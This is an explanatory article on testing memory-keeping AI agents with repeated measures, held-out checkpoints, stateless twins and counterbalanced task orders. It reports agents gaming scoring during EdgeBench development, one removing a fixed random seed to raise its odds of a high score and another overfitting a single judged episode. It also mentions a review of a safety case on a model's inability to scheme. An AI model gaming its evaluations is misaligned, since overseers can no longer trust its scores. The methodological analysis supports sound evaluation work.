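# Repeated-measures designs and growth-curve models for AI agents that accumulate memory

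## Why an agent that keeps memory has to be tested more than once

A repeated-measures design measures the same units several times, so each unit's scores are correlated. A growth curve gives the expected score at each point of the process under study. Researchers in education and medicine use the two together, for example to follow the same pupils' reading over several school years or the same patients through a course of treatment. Both tools also suit AI agents that keep notes on their own work and may get better or worse as the notes accumulate.

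An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or querying a database, reads the result and picks the next action. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, hold what it learned in training and usually don't change after release. An agent with persistent memory also saves notes, skills, tools or files that it can use in later tasks. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) treats this ability to carry information between interactions as what makes an agent adaptive. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe software in IBM's watsonx Orchestrate platform that draws one to three short lessons from each episode of an agent's work, merges them into guidelines and supplies these to the agent on later tasks. They found that the right amount of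 memory depends on the model, and that a strong model kept improving as they added guidelines.

### An agent that writes its own chess engine

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had several leading models play chess against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable skill. The weights stayed frozen, and every game began in a fresh context, with no access to the agent's earlier conversations. The agent kept only a folder it had made, containing Python tools, written strategies and text notes. After each of 20 rounds of 16 training games, the same model reviewed the games, using a stronger Stockfish setting's evaluation of every move, and proposed changes to the folder. If the changes passed a set of automatic checks, the new version replaced the old one. At every stage the agent also played held-out games, which are test games whose content and scores it never learns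 from.

One agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 began by writing a chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves. It added a search for moves that get the king out of check after it had left its king under attack, and gave the engine more search time in endgames after failing to win one while ahead. Every later game started with these repairs in place. In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5 scored 37.5 percent on held-out games with an empty folder and averaged 73.3 percent over the last five checkpoints, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

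In one small case, Singh and colleagues could check whether a change in play came from the agent's saved files. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost a training game in which it had made a queen move that, by Stockfish's evaluation, worsened its position by about a pawn. The model put that move, in that exact position, on a list of moves its engine must avoid. Two checkpoints later, the position came up again in a held-out game and the engine played a knight move instead. When the researchers removed the entry, later engines went back to the queen move. The entry therefore changed the engine's choice, but it helps only when that exact position recurs.

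A *lineage* is one agent's accumulating memory, followed from its start. In this example, it is the folder as it passes through 20 rounds of revision. *Experience* is how much activity a lineage has accumulated, counted in tasks, hours, tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) or cost. A *checkpoint* is a chosen amount of experience at which the evaluator saves the lineage's state and tests it. The evaluator tests a lineage repeatedly, as researchers test a pupil in a school study, and its scores at successive checkpoints are the repeated measures. One model can produce many lineages, which may develop differently.

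### What a single score leaves out

A score of about 37 percent on a single test at the harder chess setting could come from Claude Fable 5 on its first day, with an empty memory folder, or from GPT-5.6 Sol, which started near zero and had climbed to 36.9 percent by the last checkpoints. The near match is partly luck, since each checkpoint has only twelve held-out games. But Fable 5 was about to double its score, while Sol had already reached its best result at checkpoint 12.

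The ranking of two agents can also change over time. GPT-5.6 Sol starts below Claude Opus 4.8 and ends above it on the curve that Singh and colleagues averaged over chess, Go and Hex (a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides). Someone choosing an agent for long use would have picked the wrong one by comparing them only at the start.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests agents on more ordinary work. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where table and column names are cryptic and prices are in cents for some product groups and dollars for others. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is higher the fewer it uses. An agent that remembers what it learned from earlier questions should need fewer queries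 over time. But reward alone doesn't show how much an agent has learned, because a strong model can score high without learning anything, while a weaker one can improve a good deal and still score lower. So they also ran each system on the same tasks with its memory emptied each time, a version that may be called its *stateless twin*, and took the difference between the two as the gain from experience.

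Normalized reward and gain can rank systems differently. Reward is the percentage of the distance a system covers from a baseline common to all systems to the top score, and gain is the same percentage measured from the system's own result without memory. Asawa and colleagues gave several models a notepad that persists from one problem to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a lower reward than GPT-5.4 (3.5 versus 8.0 percent) but a larger gain (18.2 versus 7.8 percent). The 95 percent intervals overlap for reward and are well separated for gain, so the evidence that Sonnet learned more is stronger than the evidence that GPT-5.4 performed better.

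Experience often raises an agent's score, but it can also lower it. In the Go games, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 40 percent to between 10 and 25 percent over its last six checkpoints. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes one way this may happen. An agent stores a mistaken rule and acts on it, then draws new rules from the record of those actions, and the new rules repeat the mistake. The paper also reports results for ExpeL, a memory method that stores rules drawn from past runs. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 88.0 percent of the time with ExpeL and 70.4 percent as a plain agent. Llama-4-Scout succeeded 7.2 percent of the time with ExpeL and 29.3 percent without it. Whether a given agent's score will rise or fall is hard to predict from a test with empty memory.

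Accumulating memory can change an agent's safety as well as its skill. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied office assistants that handle emails, records and scheduling, with no attacker involved. In one of their examples, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about one diabetic patient and months later uses them in a reply to another. The researchers saved copies of the assistants' memory every 200 interactions, tested each copy with the same 40 requests, and counted the unsafe replies that memory had caused. On two streams of synthetic office work, several memory designs reached rates of 30 to 50 percent, while a design that favours recent material stayed mostly between 10 and 20 percent. These rates apply to a chosen set of requests and are weak evidence of how often such replies occur in a real office. But a safety test on the first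 day would miss the problem, because the memory would not yet contain anything to leak.

### Tested for days, used for months

This matters most to people who have to vouch for a system in advance. METR, a research organisation, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that one such evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe agents that serve many independent tasks over weeks or months. It is unclear whether an evaluator can claim, from tests that lasted days, that a system will lack some capability after months of use.

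An agent with persistent memory accumulates context as it runs, so an evaluator who tested it with an empty memory folder has, in a sense, tested a different system from the one that will be running in six months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related concern. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use, and Google DeepMind had based this one on a model's inability to scheme, meaning to deceive its overseers in pursuit of its own aims. The reviewers wrote counter-cases against the most important parts of the argument. One of their objections was that the boundaries of the evaluated system were unclear, given the tools and accumulated context it might have in deployment.

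Testing for longer helps only up to a point. Asawa and colleagues concede that their sequences, which run to tens of problems, are shorter than the longest deployments practitioners may care about, and that longer sequences cost more, take more time and are harder to validate. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about months of use will therefore usually have to extrapolate from a shorter record. Several checkpoints provide a basis for this, since a curve fitted to them can in principle be extended past the last one, though how far such a curve can support a claim of inability is a hard question.

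### Horizon and time horizon

The *horizon* of a test or a claim is the amount of experience it covers. If an evaluator stops after 80 tasks, the test has a horizon of 80 tasks. A claim about half a year of daily use has a horizon of half a year, no matter how long the tests supporting it were.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of single tasks by how long they take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take for the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, it was around 50 minutes. The time horizon is easy to confuse with the length of time an AI can work independently, and a METR note (2026) by one of the paper's main authors lists that distinction first among its clarifications. The two differ because an agent usually finishes the tasks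 it can do much faster than a person would.

METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. For an agent with persistent memory, those problems would be a horizon of 1,000 tasks, and the agent might be much better at the last of them than at the first. METR makes six independent runs at each task, so its figures are not designed to capture that kind of improvement. It also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project. Over enough tasks, persistent memory might give an agent that knowledge of the project. An evaluator could track this change by measuring the time horizon at several checkpoints.

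### Four invented lineages

The running example below uses invented numbers. Four lineages start from the same model with empty memories. After 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks of experience, an evaluator tests each lineage on 50 held-out tasks, which makes 200 attempts per checkpoint.

| Experience (tasks) | Successes out of 200 (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 70 | 35% |
| 20 | 84 | 42% |
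| 40 | 100 | 50% |
| 80 | 112 | 56% |

An evaluator who tested only at the end would see a score of 56 percent without knowing that the agents began at 20, while one who tested only at the start might well call them weak. All five rows together show that scores rise steeply at first and then more slowly. The first 10 tasks add 15 points, while the 40 tasks between the last two checkpoints add 6. The slowing nearly disappears when experience is measured in doublings, with gains of 7 points from 10 to 20 tasks, 8 from 20 to 40, and 6 from 40 to 80.

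Pooling the scores also hides how much the four lineages differ. Two or three lucky lineages could account for much of the rise. The usual statistical model for such data therefore gives each lineage its own deviation from the average, called a random effect.

Suppose the owner of such an agent plans to run it for 400 tasks, five times the longest horizon tested. If the score kept rising at the pace of the last stretch, it would reach an impossible 104 percent, so the gain per task has to shrink further. The rise may have nearly stopped by 80 tasks, or it may continue through several more doublings of the number of tasks, so the score after 400 tasks is unknown.

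## Testing a frozen copy of the agent at each checkpoint

An agent that accumulates memory also gains experience from tests. If it does 50 test tasks and keeps its notes on them, it has done 50 more tasks than its work record shows, and the next test will contain problems it has already seen. An evaluator can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent instead.

1. Let the lineage work until it reaches a checkpoint, and pause it between two tasks.
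2. Save everything that would carry over into its next task. For some agents this is one folder. For others it also includes a searchable store of memories, the conversation so far, or software the agent has installed.
3. Make a fresh copy of the saved state for every held-out task, and run each task from its own copy.
4. Keep the scores and transcripts where the original can't read them.
5. Delete the copies and let the original carry on from the saved state.

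Step 3 uses a separate copy for each task because a copy can learn too. Suppose the evaluator in the running example makes a single copy after 10 tasks and has it do all 50 held-out tasks, saving notes as it goes. When it starts the last one, it has already done 59 tasks. The score recorded for 10 tasks of experience is then an average over 10 to 59 tasks of experience.

Read-only memory has much the same effect. In Singh and colleagues' board-game experiments, the agent could read its folder during a game but not change it, and its scratch space lasted only for that game. Read-only memory would distort the test of an agent that normally saves notes partway through a task and uses them before the end, so disposable copies suit such an agent better.

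Researchers who study people cannot test a copy of a participant or restore the participant to an earlier state. A pupil who takes a reading test in September and again in December may do better the second time partly because she remembers the questions or has got used to the format. When an agent's weights stay fixed, its saved state holds everything that experience has changed in the agent, so restoring that state removes the test's effects on it.

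Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, define the result of such a test formally. Let $M_\tau$ be the memory after $\tau$ tasks, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the held-out tasks. The held-out accuracy at that point is

$$H(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Acc}(x_i; M_\tau),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 if the agent solves the task with that memory and 0 if it doesn't. The tasks are the same at every checkpoint, and only the memory changes.

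Saved states also let an evaluator retest the agent on earlier tasks. Dong and colleagues do this with a later version of the agent's memory and count how many results have improved or worsened. They measure forgetting separately, as the gap between the agent's best result on a task so far and its current result. Many of the memory methods they tried gained a lot overall while forgetting a lot. These repeat tests can't replace held-out tasks, because the agent has seen the repeated tasks before and may have stored the answers.

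### What still leaks

Deleting the copies protects the lineage's memory but not its environment. If a copy books appointments in a live calendar or edits a shared database during a test, the original will find the changes when it resumes, so the evaluator has to copy or reset the environment as well. In the bug-fixing task of Continual Learning Bench, for example, Asawa and colleagues open each bug in a fresh container, an isolated software environment that holds the code as it stood before the fix. Evaluators usually can't reset live websites this way.

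Test results can also reach the lineage as feedback. If held-out transcripts are saved in a folder that the agent reads when it reviews its work, the held-out tasks become training tasks. Singh and colleagues put only training games in that folder, and their playing agents had no network access and could not see other runs. An evaluator who looks at the held-out scores, rewrites the agent's instructions and restarts the weaker lineages has also used the test for training, even if no test files reached the agent.

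Using the same held-out tasks at every checkpoint is safe as long as nothing from the tests gets back to the agent. It also rules out changes in the tasks as a cause of changes in score. For Go, Singh and colleagues kept the random seeds of the held-out games fixed and changed those of the training games.

The harder problem is overlap between the work and the test. In the harder chess setting, the agents trained against Stockfish at skill levels 1 to 8 and were tested against Stockfish at levels 3 to 8, and every game began from the standard position. A lineage's training and test games therefore pass through some of the same openings, which is how GPT-5.6 Sol's list of forbidden moves came to matter in a held-out game. Whether this counts as a leak depends on the claim, because the held-out scores are fair evidence that an agent plays better against these opponents but weaker evidence that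 it plays better chess. To help test the broader claim, the agents also played a stronger Stockfish, at level 12, which they never met in training. Gains there were generally smaller or less consistent.

Sometimes an evaluator can't safely reuse a test, for instance when the copies run on a live service whose logs the original may later search. School testers usually write equivalent forms, which are sets of different questions with the same mix of topics and the same difficulty, and use a new form each time. Forms are never exactly equal, but with software agents the evaluator can measure how hard each one is for an agent without experience by running them all at the start, when every lineage's memory is empty. Giving different lineages different forms at each checkpoint then spreads any remaining differences along the curve. A form could still be unusually hard only for experienced agents,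 which a test at the start wouldn't reveal.

Singh and colleagues used new test material without equivalent forms in NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game. At each checkpoint, all the lineages played the same ten new games, which were first scored and then used for training. This design needs fewer games, because each one serves for both testing and training, and it doesn't require copying the agent. But as they acknowledge, score changes between checkpoints then reflect both learning and differences in the games' difficulty.

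### Scores over 21 checkpoints

Their chess runs follow the copy-and-test procedure closely. In the harder setting, each of the 21 checkpoints, numbered 0 to 20, had 16 training games, 12 ordinary held-out games and 12 additional held-out games against the stronger opponent. That makes 840 games per lineage, of which 504 were tests. Between checkpoints, the model had up to 50 calls to study the training games and revise its folder. The automatic checks on the new folder covered whether the files had the right structure and the tools ran, so an update that made the agent play worse could still pass. In Go, a mistake that Claude Opus 5 made while building a tool at the last checkpoint caused its score to drop sharply.

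Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent. Claude Opus 5 gained a similar amount, going from 25.0 percent to an average of 66.4 percent over checkpoints 16 to 20, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 improved modestly, mainly in the easier chess setting, where it went from 0 to 19 percent. Several of the other models stayed near their starting scores, and a few declined. GPT-5.6 Luna played poorly partly because of its own notes. Each game allowed 64 model calls, and to avoid running out, its notes at checkpoint 20 included an instruction to play the first move on the list of legal moves. It did so for about 65 percent of its held-out moves, and in one game it lost a knight and then allowed checkmate as a result.

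The ranking changed from game to game. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 20 to 80 percent on ordinary held-out games and from 0 to 50 percent against a stronger opponent. In Hex, Sol rose from 40 to 77.5 percent on ordinary held-out games and from 28.1 to 78.1 percent against a stronger opponent. In NetHack, Sol's score fell. The table gives each lineage's rounded mean NetHack score early and late in its run.

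| Model | Checkpoints 0–2 | Checkpoints 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,000 | 5,800 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 700 | 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 680 | 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 570 | 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 210 | 120 |

Only Opus 5.5 shows a clear rise. Its scores also varied widely between checkpoints, from about 3,500 to 16,700 after checkpoint 10. At that checkpoint, three of the ten games supplied 69 percent of the total score.

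Each row of the table follows a single lineage. Singh and colleagues state this for NetHack, and it appears to hold for the board games too, because their count of 27 board-game lineages matches eight models in two chess settings plus 11 pairings of model and game in Go and Hex. So nobody knows how much a second Fable 5 lineage would have differed from the first. It might have written a weaker engine in its first round and never caught up. The 21 checkpoints don't settle this, because each version of the folder builds on the one before it. The chess curve is good evidence that Fable 5 can roughly double its score, and the rise in Go makes a fluke less likely, but how often it would do so in chess is unknown.

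The starting score is also less certain than the later one, because it comes from 12 games, while the average over the last five checkpoints comes from 60. If we treat every game as an independent win or loss, the standard error is about 14 points for the starting score and 6 for the later average. Fable 5's gain of 36 points then has a standard error of about 15. The gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain, and the easiest way to reduce that uncertainty would have been to run extra games at checkpoint 0.

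### The stateless twin and the gain it measures

In NetHack, an agent with an empty folder could have played the same ten games at each checkpoint, and its scores would have shown how hard those games were. This is the job of a stateless twin. Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench around one. The benchmark has no separate held-out tests. It scores the agent on the work itself, in sequences that run from 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer to 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits that a player can exploit. For problem $t$ the gain is

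$$g_t = r_t^{\text{memory}} - r_t^{\text{twin}},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for that problem. Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for the system affects both terms, so the difference mostly reflects what the agent has accumulated.

Rewards come in different units, such as profit in poker and forecast accuracy in sales. To average over tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the headroom, which is the distance between the twin's average reward and the highest possible average, $r_{\max}$:

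$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{memory}} - \bar{r}^{\text{twin}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{twin}}}.$$

On the task with the unfamiliar product database, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without, out of a maximum of 1. Its gain of 0.346 was 43.6 percent of the possible 0.795. By the same formula, the four invented lineages, which rise from 20 to 56 percent, gain 36 of a possible 80 points, or 45 percent.

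The largest average gain, 25.4 percent, came from one of the simplest systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in its context. Claude Code with the same model gained 23.9 percent. Systems built specially to manage memory did no better. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history gave a gain of 20.1 percent and cost $18 per run. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6 percent and cost $63 per run. Mem0, which automatically extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gained 20.2 percent, about the same as keeping the full history.

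These averages can hide large differences between tasks. Sonnet 4.6's 18.2 percent gain with a notepad combines a gain of about 75 percent of the headroom in sales forecasting with a loss of about 25 percent in poker. Over the 120 poker hands, the agent won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) without notes and 115 with them.

Dividing by headroom can magnify noise when the twin scores near the maximum. If the twin scores 95 out of 100 and the agent with memory scores 97, the normalised gain is 40 percent, even though the two-point difference may be noise. The maximum can also be an estimate, as in poker, where it comes from a simulated expert who knows each opponent's strategy in advance.

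Asawa and colleagues ran each twin only once per task, which is a weakness of the benchmark. They reasoned that the order of the problems can't affect an agent without memory, but its score can still vary by chance. In poker, the twins of four different memory systems, all using GPT-5.4, won between 81 and 142 big blinds. Some of that spread may come from differences in the systems' prompts. However, the error margins reported for gain in each task are the same as those for reward, so they leave out uncertainty in the twin's score. The gains are therefore less certain than the reported margins suggest, and it would be better to run the twin as many times as the agent with memory.

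If the held-out tasks are fixed, the twin's score is the agent's score at checkpoint 0, because emptying the agent's memory returns it to its starting state. The evaluator needs to run the twin again only if something other than memory might have changed, such as the test tasks or the websites they use. Comparing the agent with its twin can't show whether a gain came from experience or from extra computation, because an agent that reviews its games also spends more time thinking about chess. Singh and colleagues note that their experiments don't settle this question, and suggest a comparison with agents that have the same budget for review but get no feedback from their games.

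### The order of the tasks

A lineage's early tasks shape its first notes, which shape how it handles everything afterwards. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested how much this matters. They ran agents based on GPT-5-mini on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. Without memory, the agent completed 54.8 percent of the tasks. They then added ReasoningBank, which draws short lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. With it, the agent completed 56.3 percent in the benchmark's default order, but only 49.8 and 50.7 percent in two shuffled orders. Each figure is an average over three runs.

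Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the default task order, which runs roughly from easy to hard. The agent without memory succeeds on about 75 percent of the tasks at the beginning and on fewer than 40 percent after task 150. In that order, an agent with memory draws its first lessons mostly from tasks it can do.

The loss under shuffling is better established than the gain. The gain of 1.5 points was not statistically significant with three runs ($p = 0.23$), nor was the slightly smaller gain with six ($p = 0.07$). The loss appeared in both shuffled orders and with a second method, Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. Two other models did worse with ReasoningBank in the shuffled order than in the default one, though Gemini 2.5 Pro ended only about a point below its score without memory. Order mattered little on VisualWebArena, a related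 benchmark that requires agents to interpret images, where ReasoningBank did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Ye and colleagues didn't run the tasks from hard to easy, and shuffling them may change more than the order of difficulty, for instance by separating similar tasks that used to follow one another.

A single early task can have lasting effects. The map site sometimes failed to load its route planner, so the agent estimated the distance from the coordinates in the page address. It used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was sometimes good enough to pass, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent later retrieved the lesson and used it instead of the route planner. Ye and colleagues gave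 the model that writes the lessons more information, including the scoring rules and a warning against methods the browser didn't support. This raised the score in one shuffled order from 49.8 to 52.7 percent, still below the score of the agent without memory.

Held-out tests and stateless twins solve only part of this problem. They keep a run of hard tasks from looking like a decline in the agent, but they don't change what the agent learned from meeting those tasks early. A curve from one task order therefore describes an agent that learned from the tasks in that order. Ye and colleagues recommend several runs and randomised task orders.

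The simplest way to follow this advice is to give each lineage its own random task order. With only a few lineages, chance may still put the easy tasks early in most of them. The evaluator can avoid this by counterbalancing, which means dividing the tasks into blocks and ordering the blocks so that each appears equally often in each position across lineages. In the running example, the 80 tasks could form four blocks of 20, labelled A to D.

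| Lineage | Tasks 1–20 | Tasks 21–40 | Tasks 41–60 | Tasks 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | C | A | D | B |
| 4 | D | C | B | A |

Each block appears once in every position and comes directly after every other block exactly once. The average score at the 20-task checkpoint therefore doesn't depend on which block came first in a single order. Within each block, the evaluator can still shuffle the tasks separately for every lineage.

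Some sequences have an order that the evaluator should keep. In the product-database task, the database changes after question 20, making part of what the agent has learned out of date, and the task is partly meant to test whether the agent notices. Asawa and colleagues shuffle questions only within each stage of such a task. If the agent's real work will arrive in a known pattern, such as simple requests first and harder ones later, test orders should follow that pattern too, because results from a random order would describe a different deployment.

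With one lineage per order, as in the table, the average curve is balanced, but the evaluator can't tell whether lineage 3 did badly because of its order or because of an unlucky early lesson. To separate the two, the evaluator needs several lineages per order. Ye and colleagues ran each of their three orders three times, and on some groups of tasks the best and worst runs in the same order differed by 8 points or more.

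## Choosing the score and the measure of experience

A growth curve plots a score against a measure of experience, and its shape depends partly on which score and which measure the evaluator picks. Four kinds of score are common:

- The held-out score comes from testing copies of the agent at a checkpoint.
- A moving average is the share of recent work tasks that the agent solved, for example of the last 20.
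- A cumulative average is the share that it has solved of all its work tasks so far.
- The best score so far is the highest score it has reached up to that point.

### When a sudden improvement looks gradual

Suppose a lineage solves 20 percent of its work tasks through task 40, then saves a tool that permanently raises its success rate to 60 percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the held-out tasks are as hard as the work tasks and that results don't vary by chance.

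| Tasks completed | Held-out score | Average of last 20 tasks | Cumulative average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 60 | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| 80 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 160 | 60% | 60% | 50% |

The held-out score jumps at the first test after the agent saves the tool, and the moving average catches up within 20 tasks. The cumulative average after $n$ tasks is $60 - 1600/n$ percent, so it doesn't come within a point of 60 until task 1,600. Someone who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the agent is still slowly learning at task 160, although it hasn't changed since task 40.

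Declines are even easier to miss. If the success rate fell from 60 to 50 percent after task 80, when the cumulative average was 40 percent, the average would keep rising because the success rate would still be above it.

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case. MemGuard is a memory method in which a language model grades each finished task and attaches the grade to the lessons drawn from it. The grade later helps decide which lessons to retrieve, merge or retire. On four benchmarks, the researchers plotted cumulative averages after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the tasks. The averages for the methods they compared are close at first and separate later. In a longer test, an agent based on Qwen-3.5-Plus worked through 2,294 software issues in the order users had filed them. The table shows the percentage of issues the agent resolved with MemGuard minus the percentage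 it resolved with ReasoningBank.

| Part of the stream | Cumulative gap at its end | Gap within that part |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second fifth | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Third fifth | 1.56 | 4.04 |
| Fourth fifth | 2.24 | 4.25 |
| Last fifth | 2.96 | 5.88 |

In the last fifth, MemGuard's lead was twice the cumulative figure. The gaps for individual fifths are noisier, though, because each fifth holds about 459 issues and there were two runs per method. The standard error of a single gap could be as large as 2.3 points. The evidence that the lead grew over the whole stream is fairly good, but the jump between the second and third fifths could be chance.

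A reader who has only a cumulative curve can often undo the averaging. If $C_a$ and $C_b$ are the cumulative averages after $a$ and $b$ tasks, the average over the tasks in between is

$$\frac{b\,C_b - a\,C_a}{b - a}.$$

In the invented lineage, the cumulative average is 33.3 percent at task 60 and 40 percent at task 80. The success rate over tasks 61 to 80 is therefore $(80 \times 40 - 60 \times 33.3)/20$, or 60 percent, which is the agent's true success rate at that stage.

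Cumulative averages are also unreliable near the start, when they rest on few tasks. Dong and colleagues measure how far such a curve falls from its peak to its end. For Agent Workflow Memory with Qwen3-8B on the ALFWorld household tasks, the curve fell 48.6 points to end at 51.4 percent, so at its peak the agent had solved every task so far. Memory may have made the agent worse after that, but a run of easy tasks at the start would produce the same drop.

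Moving averages avoid most of this, but they require choosing a window. With a true success rate of 50 percent, an average over 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 points. A window of 100 tasks cuts that to 5 points but takes 100 tasks to fully reflect a jump in the success rate. Neighbouring points on either kind of average also share most of their tasks, so their errors are correlated, and a curve fitted to them as if they were independent will look more certain than it is. Both averages use the agent's ordinary work, so they vary with task difficulty unless a stateless twin does the same tasks. The held-out score is usually the best choice for claims about how capable an agent has become.

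### Best so far, and luck

A best-so-far score can never fall, because a new result counts only if it beats the old one. It also rises without any learning. If an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task on each independent try, the probability that it has solved it at least once after $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If each try succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one success is 10 percent after one try, 41 percent after five and 65 percent after ten. Similarly, for graded scores, if $F(s)$ is the probability that one try scores $s$ or less, the best of $k$ independent tries scores $s$ or less with probability $F(s)^k$, which shrinks as $k$ grows.

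The largest recent study of how agents improve over time, *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses best-so-far scores. This benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. In one, the agent must reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave from the detectors' raw data. Human experts needed an estimated 57 hours per task on average. The researchers ran each of five models three times on every task, for 12 hours each time.

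The agent works in one container and submits its results to a judge in another, which runs hidden tests and returns feedback such as a score or a list of failures. To track progress between submissions, the software also scores a snapshot of the agent's work at fixed intervals, but doesn't show the agent these scores. Zhu and colleagues average the best score so far across tasks, and the averages follow a smooth S-shaped curve.

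EdgeBench measures learning within one long task. It does not measure memory carried across tasks, because every run starts from scratch. A best-so-far score suits this setting because the agent produces a single program, proof or report and can go back to its best version. But an agent that must handle new tasks every day does not benefit from having performed better last month unless its operator restores the memory it had then.

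In one run of the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The best-so-far curve rises from 42.8 to 67.0 and does not show the submissions that scored lower than earlier ones.

While developing the tasks, Zhu and colleagues also found agents that benefited from luck. One agent playing NetHack removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501 and its mean was 484. In a task to teach a simulated robot to walk, the judge at first scored only one fixed episode. One run reached 301.5 on that episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks and began scoring variable behaviour over hidden sets of seeds.

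To find out how much of a rising curve is luck, they ran a control with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 of the tasks. In one condition, the agent worked for 12 hours without a break and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts. They wiped everything between attempts and kept the best result. They estimated the expected best of $k$ attempts by averaging the highest score over every group of $k$ out of the six. For example, if the six attempts scored 20, 25, 30, 30, 35 and 40, the expected best would be 30 for one attempt, 34.3 for two, 36.5 for three and 40 for all six, even though the agent learned nothing between attempts.

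The continuous run reached 43.0, and the best of six restarts reached 36.1, or 84 percent of that score. The 6.9-point gap is good evidence that this model learns during a run. But the restarts also lost unfinished work and had to set up each task again, so part of the gap may reflect time saved rather than learning. Without a restart control, an evaluator can't tell how much of a best-so-far curve's height comes from learning.

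The same bias arises when someone tests a lineage at several checkpoints and reports the best score. In the running example, each checkpoint has 200 attempts. If the true score were 50 percent at all five checkpoints, each measured score would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the highest of the five would average about 54 percent. An operator who wants to deploy the best checkpoint should retest it on new tasks before reporting its score.

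### Gains that stay with the task stream

Dong and colleagues built the evaluation framework SeqMem-Eval because a single average can combine several different effects of memory. It separately measures accuracy on the work tasks as they arrive, accuracy on held-out tasks, the effect of later memory on earlier tasks (backward transfer), and forgetting.

Their results for ExpeL show why the first two need separate tests. They ran one version that allowed up to three tries per task and another that allowed a single try. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B had these scores:

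| Version | Online accuracy (500 problems) | Held-out accuracy (280 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.6% | 67.5% |
| ExpeL, one try | 73.4% | 70.0% |
| ExpeL, up to three tries | 80.2% | 67.5% |

The version with three tries gained 11.6 points on the work tasks and nothing on the held-out ones. Most of its gain on the work tasks probably came from the extra tries, which help with the current problem but may leave nothing useful in memory. The gain was also far smaller than independent tries would produce. Three independent tries at 68.6 percent each would succeed 97 percent of the time, but a model that fails a problem once tends to fail it again.

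The same pattern appeared on a set of programming problems, where three tries raised online accuracy from 81.8 to 90.9 percent but held-out accuracy stayed at 75.0 percent. The held-out set has only 32 problems, so the mathematics result is stronger evidence.

The other two measures come from retesting the agent on earlier tasks. If $a_t$ is its result on a task (1 or 0) $t$ memory updates after it first met that task, and a bar marks the average over tasks, they are

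$$\mathrm{BWT}(t) = \overline{a_t - a_0}, \qquad F(t) = \overline{\max(a_0, \dots, a_t) - a_t}.$$

Backward transfer, $\mathrm{BWT}$, is a net change. If three of ten old tasks go from failure to success and three others go from success to failure, $\mathrm{BWT}$ is zero, while forgetting, $F$, is at least 30 percent. Dong and colleagues found that backward transfer was often positive for recent tasks but didn't reliably grow with more experience. Even right after a memory update, the agent was often less than 5 points better at the task that had prompted the update.

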